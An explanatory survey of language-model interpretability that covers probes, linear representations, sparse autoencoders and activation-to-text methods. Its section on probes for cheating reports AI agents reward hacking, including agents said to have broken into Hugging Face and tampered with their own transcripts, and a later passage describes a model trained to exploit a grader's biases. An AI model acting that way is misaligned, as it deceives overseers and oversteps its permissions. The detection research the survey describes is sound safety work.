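# How large language models represent information, and whether their concepts can be discovered

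## What OpenAI asked outside researchers, and the terms needed to answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of writing. Nobody writes the rules the program ends up following, and interpretability is the field that tries to recover them by examining the trained model. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has asked for outside help in this field. Its *Researcher Access Program*, which subsidises outside research on its models, asks "How do these models work, mechanistically?" It also asks whether researchers can identify "what concepts they're using", "extract latent knowledge from the model", draw conclusions about its training, or "predict surprising future behavior".

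A mechanistic answer names the steps inside the model that turn an input into an output. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives one for a narrow case, in which Llama-3.1-8B, a model whose weights Meta has published, works out which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 into February. The concepts in this account are the month, the number of months to add and the running total.

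Latent knowledge is information that a model holds but does not state in its answers, and the same experiments found some. Llama often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong. When the researchers copied the relevant part of its internal state into a plain addition problem, the model gave the correct total (here 30) in 63% of trials, so it had often done the sum but failed to convert it to a month. Someone who knew about that conversion step could also have guessed where the model would fail, which is what predicting behaviour from mechanism means. A typical question about training is whether a given document was among the training texts, and *LUMIA* (2024) tried to answer it from a model's internal state.

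OpenAI's programme page, which has an update notice dated February 3, 2025 and was still online in August 2026, lists a small grant of up to $1,000 in credits for OpenAI's API (application programming interface). The API lets a customer's software send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and get text back. The credits work with any publicly available OpenAI model and expire after 12 months. OpenAI reviews applications every March, June, September and December. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must have an active affiliation with a research organisation or be a nonprofit that does research. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application*, as of June 2026, has the same financial terms but omits interpretability from its list of areas, so it is unclear how much OpenAI still wants the interpretability question answered.

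There is a harder problem than the money. OpenAI's question is about mechanism, and the credits pay for a service that shows none of it. Researchers who want to look inside a model generally go elsewhere: the team behind *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) wanted to know whether a chatbot keeps a picture of its user's age, gender, education and income, and picked the open model LLaMa2Chat-13B because the work required internal activations. Closer ties to the company do not necessarily help. OpenAI told applicants to its 2026 safety fellowship that they would get API credits but "will not have internal system access". (Its 2026 agreements with outside assessors are a separate arrangement.)

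### The parts of a language model

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer revises the list, using the lists for earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, each activation has 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token sentence produces about 1.3 million numbers.

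Weights are the numbers that determine how each layer revises the activations. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every text, while the activations vary with the text. Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion weights.

Each layer contains a feed-forward network, or MLP, made up of neurons. For each token, a neuron computes a single value from weighted sums of the incoming activation, then adds back a fixed pattern scaled by that value. Feucht and colleagues traced the additions described above to 28 neurons at layer 18, about 0.2% of the roughly 14,000 neurons in that layer.

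After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into output probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary, adding up to 1. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) shows how sharply these probabilities can change with context. The seven day names had a combined probability of 0.739 when Llama was asked questions like which day comes two days after Monday, but only 0.021 at the end of sentences like "On Monday, she missed her train".

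### Present, readable and used

A representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information about something, whether or not the model uses it. A concept is a distinction that the model represents and that affects what the model does. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor et al., 2025), a software library for extracting concepts from open models, defines concepts similarly, as "interpretable computational features used by the model".

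To get from a representation to a concept, a researcher has to establish three things that are easy to run together.

- **The information is present.** Some procedure, however elaborate, could work it out from the activations.
- **It is readable.** A simple rule is enough, usually a weighted sum with a cut-off.
- **The model uses it.** Changing the information changes the output in the way one would expect.

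We learn little about a model by finding that its activations contain information about a text's author, because activations computed from a text can easily hold nearly as much of that information as the text does. They can't hold more, and *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) uses this limit to build a method for judging such results. Information can also be present without being readable. Suppose two numbers in an activation are each 0 or 1, and a property holds exactly when they differ. The two numbers fully determine the property, but no weighted sum of them with a single cut-off will pick out the right cases.

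The hard case is information that is present in a model's activations and readable from them but has no effect on its output. People writing in a second language leave traces of their first in their spelling and phrasing. In *Native Language Identification with Big Bird Embeddings*, Kramp, Cassani and Emmery (2023) fed Reddit posts to Big Bird, a language model, and trained classifiers on the numbers it computed. The classifiers identified the writers' native languages far better than systems built on hand-designed linguistic features. If a model were trained only to continue such posts, and erasing every trace of the native language from its activations left all its output probabilities unchanged, the model would represent the writer's native language without having a concept of it.

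That last assumption needs stating because it often fails for real models. In *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models*, Zhang and Salle (2023) asked GPT-4 for the writer's native language, and it answered correctly for 91.7% of a standard set of essays. *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities* (2026) describes another method that needs no activations, which compares the probabilities a model gives to the words of an essay under each candidate language. A model may therefore ignore the information in one task and depend on it in another, so a claim that the information goes unused has to name the task.

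Experiments on actual models show the same gap between what can be read from a model's activations and what the model uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies models trained on strings of brackets. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from activations, estimated how deeply the brackets were nested, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. Deleting that information from the main stream of activations did not reduce the model's performance on the harder tests. However, interventions at the step that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on showed that depth played a part there.

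A model can also use information to different degrees. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), a model judged statements true or false while researchers removed small sets of components from its activations. Removing components that mattered to both a probe and the model flipped the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing components that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

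Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend this kind of test, called an intervention, in which researchers remove or change the information and check whether later computation changes as predicted. They also advise caution about null results, because later parts of a model can partly compensate for a disabled part. A changed answer is therefore stronger evidence that the model uses the information than an unchanged answer is that it doesn't.

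### Concepts as directions

Most methods for finding concepts assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, a fixed set of weights over the numbers in an activation. The weighted sum says how strongly the concept is present. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but three will do to show the arithmetic. Take the activation (2, 1, 0) and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0):

2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 2.0

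The activation (0, 0, 5) would score 0 on the same direction, and changing its third number would not affect the score. An intervention can also move an activation along a direction. Adding (0.6, 0.8, 0) to the original activation gives (2.6, 1.8, 0), which scores 3.0, and subtracting twice the direction gives (0.8, −0.6, 0), which scores 0. If the direction represents a concept that the model uses, the output should change accordingly.

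The idea that models store concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its appeal goes back to a 2013 finding about the lists of numbers that earlier language models assigned to words. Subtracting the list for "queen" from the list for "king" gave nearly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as though a single direction stood for gender. Researchers have since reported directions for sentiment, political leaning, truthfulness, the latitude and longitude of places, and many other concepts, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026).

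Researchers disagree about how much of this amounts to one hypothesis. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that every concept a model uses is a direction, so a single counterexample would refute it. The weak form is that only some concepts are directions. Lee and colleagues object that no experiment could refute the weak form, because its defenders can always reply that the counterexample is not one of those concepts. They want each claim to specify the model, the layer, the concept and the data, and whether it is about reading the concept or about the model's use of it.

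Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make a related point about the arithmetic in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A direction for reading and a direction for pushing are different objects, though both are lists of numbers. Suppose the list (0.6, 0.8, 0) serves as both. If we record the first number of every activation in units half the size, the activation (2, 1, 0) becomes (4, 1, 0). The reading weights must then become (0.3, 0.8, 0) to give the same score of 2.0, while the added list must become (1.2, 0.8, 0) to produce the same push. So a direction that reads a concept well need not be the right one to push along.

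*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for today's type of language model, though many concepts do fit a direction approximately. The best-known exception is the days of the week, which lie in calendar order around a circle in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They found the circle using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned items.

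No single direction can capture that circular arrangement. If Monday is at angle zero and each later day is a seventh of a turn further on, Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62 along the line through Monday. A second direction, at right angles to the first, separates them, with 0.78 for Tuesday and −0.78 for Sunday. The days therefore need two directions, which contradicts the assumption of one direction per concept. Engels and colleagues accept that the representation is still linear in a broader sense, because the circle lies in a flat plane.

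The circle also illustrates the difference between a representation that researchers can read and one that the model uses. GPT-2 has the circle, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is", about as many as it would get by guessing. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. When Engels and colleagues moved the activation in those two models from one day's place on the circle to another's, the answers changed accordingly. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation. The researchers took this as evidence that the models calculate with the circle.

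Feucht and colleagues dispute that for Llama-3.1-8B, which they say does the sum in ordinary base-10 numbers. The answer begins to form at layer 18, but they could not reliably find a circle for it at that position until layers 22 to 25. The two results are compatible if the model uses the circle to identify the day in the question but not to do the addition. Moving the point on the circle would then change the answer, just as changing the day's name in the question would.

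Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" sits slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle were a continuous clock. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size. When they pushed Llama's activation halfway to the next day, its predicted train departure time moved by less than 0.02 hours, while equally strong pushes off the circle moved it by one to two hours.

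### API access and inside access

The experiments on circles all required inside access, the ability to read and change a model's weights and activations. A researcher with this access can record the activation at any layer for any token, overwrite part of it while the model runs, and compare the output probabilities before and after.

API access means using a model through its provider's interface, without seeing its weights or activations. Researchers can change the prompt and any settings the provider offers, and they see the model's text output, plus output probabilities if the provider returns them. Providers could give more access than this without releasing the model. *Structured Access for Third Party Research* treats an API as a possible way to give outside researchers the minimum access their work needs, and finds little clarity about which functions would be most useful to them.

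When GPT-4 correctly names a writer's native language through an API, the information must be somewhere in the model and must have affected the answer. But we can't tell from the answer which layer holds the information, or whether it is represented as a direction. We learn even less from a wrong answer, since Llama often had the right total but named the wrong month. Researchers can study the internals of an open model instead, but Lee and colleagues warn that a direction found in one model may not exist in another with different training or design, so a result from Llama is at best a lead on how OpenAI's models work.

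## Testing for a concept chosen in advance

The most direct way to look for a chosen concept in a model is to train a probe, a classifier that predicts the concept from the model's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the sentiment of film reviews. She labels each review 1 for positive or 0 for negative, runs it through the model, and records the activation at one layer for one token, often the last. She then trains the probe on most of these activations and tests it on the rest, without changing the model's weights.

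The usual classifier is

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is a direction, w · h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant that sets the cut-off. The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability. The activation (2, 1, 0) scored 2.0 on the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). With b = −1, the sigmoid's input is 2 − 1 = 1, and p is about 0.73. The activation (0, 0, 5) scored 0, so its input is −1 and p is about 0.27. Training adjusts w and b in small steps until p is close to 1 for the positive reviews and close to 0 for the negative ones. For a quantity such as latitude, the researcher drops the sigmoid and fits the weighted sum to the quantity.

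The method can only find concepts that somebody thought to label. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) warn in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that a fixed list of concepts may miss new ones that the model has formed.

### The Othello experiment

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-type model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the moves in each game, each labelled as one of 60 playable squares, and included nothing about the board or the rules. After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before.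 A second model, trained on games that left out one of the four possible opening moves, still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time, so memorising games can't explain the result.

The researchers then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than their error rate of about 27% on an untrained copy of the network. Probes with a hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, but were wrong about 26% of the time on the untrained copy. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

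Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned that second conclusion in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They studied the same model but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by colour. A disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine the two. When Garg repeated the comparison, a linear probe was right 99% of the time with the new labels and 74% with the old ones. The earlier linear probes had failed because of their labels, so a probe that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

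To test whether the model used the board state that the probe read from its activations, Li and colleagues edited that state. They chose one square in a game in progress and adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed, for example from white to black. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because the model otherwise partly restored the old board from the earlier moves. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed as errors. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. On 1,000 further boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

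Editing the activations gives stronger evidence than reading them because the edit changed the board they represented while the list of moves stayed the same. If the model had not used the pattern, it would have kept predicting moves for the original board.

### Places and dates in Llama-2

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) tested for concepts in a model trained on ordinary language rather than a board game. Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of 39,585 places through Meta's Llama-2 and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They also trained probes to predict the locations of places within the United States and New York City, and three sets of dates. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. With the largest version of Llama-2, R² was 0.91 for the world,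 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York. It was 0.84 for the death years of historical figures. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

Gurnee and Tegmark considered another possible explanation, that the model represents only which country a place is in and the probe learns from its labels where the countries are. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to the place's true location than it put the place itself. Leaving the country out raised this error from 7% to 16%, while random guessing would give 50%. The probes tended to get the direction of the missing country right but not its position, and the researchers called this weak evidence for a real map.

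They also intervened on how the model represents dates. One neuron in the smallest Llama-2 had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed the neuron's value while the model completed a sentence saying that a work "was written in 19", the predicted decade changed. This is evidence that the model uses its representation of dates, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the map.

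The spelling of a place's name partly predicts its location. Garg predicted locations from two- to four-letter fragments of the names, without any language model, and got an R² of 0.61 for the world and 0.33 for New York. The world result easily holds up against this baseline, but the New York result doesn't, because names there often contain a borough or a street number.

### What a high score can hide

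Spelling illustrates a general objection to probes, which is that the score may reflect the probe's own learning, or information that the model contains but doesn't use. Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed the first possibility in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

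| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes perform equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 neurons could have memorised almost any set of labels. Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their order by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second.

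In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object to the control task's design. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The control therefore rewards pure memorising and looks little like language. Later researchers have designed controls for the specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. Activations from early steps succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the step. The controls therefore shuffle the labels among activations from the same step, and all 50 probes in the main results outperform them.

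*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, says that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This is too strong if it means that the model has worked the property out. The Llama-2 probes for a chatbot user's age, gender, education and income were 94 to 98% accurate, but Garg reached 92 to 98% using only the words of the conversations, which another model had written to reveal those attributes. No control for memorising would show that the attributes can be predicted from the words alone.

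Researchers can also compare the model with an untrained one. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found regions that seemed to respond to social emotions, because they had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since probes, sparse autoencoders and even interventions can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

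The proposed remedy is a significance test. Researchers apply the same method to, say, 100 copies of the network with random weights and count how many do at least as well as the trained network. If k of them do, the p-value is (k + 1)/101. In a test on BERT, an older language model from Google, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer but did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the random copies only at the middle layers.

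BERT may still have information about sentiment, because even random layers scramble the words of a review without erasing them, and the words reveal much of the sentiment. The test measures how much training has added. For the map of the world, the results were mixed. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, the number lists for the words already gave an R² of about 0.45 before the first layer. Random layers lowered this to 0.38, and the trained layers ended significantly above 0.38.

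Neither comparison shows whether the model uses the information. Testing that requires interventions, which can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons* gives the example of a system that copies its input to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either holds a 1. If researchers switch off either place, the other explains everything the system does. Researchers who try only one of these tests will therefore report a complete explanation that conflicts with the one they would have got from the other. Setting A and B separately to chosen values reveals both routes. In a large model, nobody knows beforehand how many routes there are, so a successful edit such as the one in Othello shows that a pattern can change the output, but doesn't rule out other ways the model could produce it.

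### Looking for truth without labels

Probes need labels, which is awkward for latent knowledge, because the interesting cases are those where the model knows something that the researcher doesn't. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. They turned each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded an activation for each. From every "Yes" activation they subtracted the average "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No", so that the probe couldn't simply detect the last word. They then trained a probe of the usual form to give each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", with as small a penalty as possible:

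[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Neither term uses the correct answers. The first is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second discourages the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. It is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for a bias towards one option, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. A more informative test used UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. When Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the information was still present in the model even though its answers had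 got worse.

Properties other than truth also satisfy the formula. For example, a probe could give the pair 1 and 0 if the question mentions an animal, and 0 and 1 if it doesn't, and the penalty would always be zero. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that such a probe can exist for any yes-or-no property of a question. The proof doesn't show that training will find these probes, so they also ran experiments.

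In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on the reviews' sentiment dropped to chance, and many of them sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In another experiment, they inserted a sentence about what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues concede that these probes may simply have detected whether the word in Alice's sentence matched the answer at the end. In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the probes then predicted Alice's answers about companies, while the rest did not, even though the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

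The UnifiedQA result still stands, but consistency is no longer a reason to trust it, because consistency doesn't single out the model's knowledge. More consistency conditions may not help. Representing the beliefs of many different people would help a model predict what they will write, and those beliefs can be just as consistent as knowledge.

Probes trained with labels have done better at finding something like truth. Garg re-examined probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as whether one is larger than another. These probes judged Spanish–English translations correctly 97% of the time, while a classifier given only the wording of the statements did no better than chance. But someone still has to supply the labels, and nobody can check the probe on questions that only the model can answer.

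### Probes for cheating

Today's probes look for more complicated things. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, September 2026) reports on probes for reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted, for instance by stealing the answer key. Reading a model's transcript doesn't always reveal reward hacking. Goodfire, an interpretability company, cites a July incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how to cheat on an evaluation, then tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

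Goodfire studied three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents, and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs. The rate depends partly on a broad definition, since Goodfire's examples range from copying a remembered solution, against instructions, to reasoning about hidden tests. To find a direction for reward hacking, the researchers averaged the activations for each of two groups of simple synthetic code examples and subtracted one average from the other, a method called difference in means. They then looked for the internet texts that scored highest on this direction. One was about computers designed to be fast only during speed tests, and another about a program that hid information in an image to cheat. Neither text is code, which suggests that the direction represents something more general than the examples it came from.

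According to Goodfire, the probes work well on data quite unlike their training data, and they catch hacks that a second language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning. They also take little enough computation to run while the agent works, but running them requires access to the activations, which an API does not provide. Any accuracy figure for such a probe needs to be compared with the rate of hacking, because if 96% of runs involve a hack, a monitor that flags every run is right 96% of the time.

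Detection supports the claim that a readable signal accompanies the hacking, which is weaker than the claim in Goodfire's title that the models "know". The signal might help produce the hack, or it might arise because the agent has just read or written something about tests and scores. Researchers could test whether it helps produce the hack by subtracting the direction while the agent works and checking whether the agent cheats less than it does after equally large changes in random directions. A monitor can work either way, as long as the signal keeps appearing when the model cheats.

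## Finding concepts that nobody chose in advance

Researchers can discover a model's concepts without guessing them first by examining its parts and working out what each one responds to. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI did this for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a small open model with 307,200 neurons (48 layers of 6,400). They used GPT-4 because examining that many neurons by hand would take far too long.

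### Explaining GPT-2's neurons with GPT-4

The procedure has three steps, which GPT-4 and the researchers' software repeated for each neuron.

1. **Explain.** The researchers ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 and recorded the neuron's activation on every token, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023). They showed GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation, such as "days of the week".
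2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 received the explanation and some excerpts, without the activations, and estimated how active the neuron would be on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. **Score.** The software computed the correlation between the estimates and the real activations. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means that the explanation was no help.

Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. A correlation of 0.8 means the estimates account for 64% of the variation in the neuron's activity. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) gives the average score as 0.15, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting".

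The study revealed nothing about how GPT-4 works, because it used GPT-4 to explain another model. Researchers can also pay to use an explainer model through an API (OpenAI released code for this), but they must be able to read the activations of the model being explained.

Even the high scores overstated how well the explanations fit. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) used new sentences to test 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. The neurons were active in 64% of the cases that their explanations covered, and the explanations covered 50% of the cases in which the neurons were active. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

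The original scores missed such errors because they used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with the highest activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". The top excerpts all contain "2000", so the explanation fits them. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it, so the mistake almost always goes unnoticed.

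Huang and colleagues also gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced a neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about a different year. If the model used that neuron to identify the year, its answer should have changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons they tested had this effect, so a neuron with a good explanation need not correspond to a concept that the model uses.

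### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

OpenAI suggested that many neurons might respond to several distinct concepts, which no short explanation could cover. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading hypothesis for why they exist is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons because the concepts share neurons.

A layer with two neurons can represent three concepts, A, B and C, by giving them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are evenly spaced around a circle. If only A is present, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot product is 1 with A's direction and −0.5 with each of the other two, so a cut-off at zero picks out A. If A and B are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the dot products are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and −1 for C. If all three are present, the directions sum to zero, and the activation is the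 same as if none were present. The arrangement therefore works only if few concepts are present at once, which is plausible for language, since most sentences involve few of the concepts a model represents. But neither neuron stands for a single concept, so trying to explain the neurons one at a time would be confusing.

A sparse autoencoder, the tool that found the circle of weekdays, tries to recover the separate directions. Trained on a large number of the model's activations, it approximates each activation h as a sum:

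h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a direction from a learned dictionary, b is a constant, and each f says how strongly its direction is present. The autoencoder computes every f from h, and none can be negative. The dictionary usually has many more directions than h has numbers. Training adjusts both the directions and the way the autoencoder computes the strengths, so as to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

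where ĥ is the sum that is meant to reproduce h. The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how much this matters. Some versions have no penalty and simply keep the k largest strengths.

The penalty is needed because there are more directions than numbers in an activation, so many different sums can produce it. In the example, strengths of 1, 1 and 0 for A, B and C give (0.5, 0.87), but so do strengths of 2, 2 and 1. The first set adds up to 2 and the second to 5, so the penalty favours the first, which is the correct one, with only A and B present.

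After a direction is found, a person or a language model still has to work out what it represents, usually by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. This approach has the same problems as the 2023 explanations.

In June 2024, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* reported a dictionary of 16 million directions for GPT-4, many of which people could interpret. The work required OpenAI's own access to the model's internals. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's approximations of them, the model performed only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The dictionary was evidently missing much of the information that GPT-4 needed.

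If a dictionary listed the model's concepts, training it twice should give mostly the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of about 131,000 directions on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that the dictionaries shared only 30% of their directions.

Researchers have also had difficulty showing that dictionaries outperform simpler tools. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary probes with probes that read how strongly the dictionary's features were active, on 113 datasets. The tests included conditions in which a good dictionary should help, such as few examples or wrong labels. The dictionary probes did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage.

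A third problem is that directions can look meaningful in a network that has learned nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that directions from trained models and from models with random weights received similar scores from an automatic explainer. As in the tests on BERT, the information may come from the words themselves rather than from anything the model learned.

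These results are good reasons not to treat a dictionary as an inventory of the concepts a model represents. They matter less to a researcher who uses the dictionary to find one candidate direction and then intervenes on that direction to test whether the model uses it.

### Reading activations out as words

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two methods in 2026 that produce words directly, with no dictionary to label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, and the finished systems recover 60 to 80% of the variance in the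 activations. Unlike activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, these systems don't need a question.

The descriptions have led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found some. In a separate test, AI agents had to find out why a model behaved oddly. Its developers had secretly trained it to exploit the known biases of a system that graded its answers. Agents with natural language autoencoders could identify the cause without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, because they had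 directions for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

The training doesn't require descriptions to be true, though, and many of their claims are invented. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input text against the text itself. Claims about its general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Claims about what the model is thinking are harder to check, so the researchers edited some descriptions and used the reconstructed activations to intervene on the model. In one case, Claude was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". When they changed the description to be about a mouse, Claude ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead about half the time.

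*How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives a stronger reason for caution. It compares two of these systems, both trained on the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The first began training in the usual way, with another model's guesses about what Qwen was representing, while the second began with deliberately false guesses. The second system recovered 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the first, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Only 7.6% of the first system's claims were plausible, down from 21% before the reconstruction training. Anthropic's system for Opus 4.6 did much better, with 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details judged plausible. Still, the Qwen comparison shows that accurate reconstruction is no evidence that a description is true. Consistency was an equally poor guide in Burns and colleagues' search for truth.

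*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) describes Anthropic's second method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which gives only a list of single words but leaves less room for invention. For each layer, the researchers measured how a tiny change in the activation there would change the final activation for that token and later ones, then averaged the results over 1,000 texts to get a grid of numbers, J. To read an activation, they multiply it by J and apply the model's usual conversion from final activations to output probabilities. This ranks the words that the activation would tend to make the model say, now or later.

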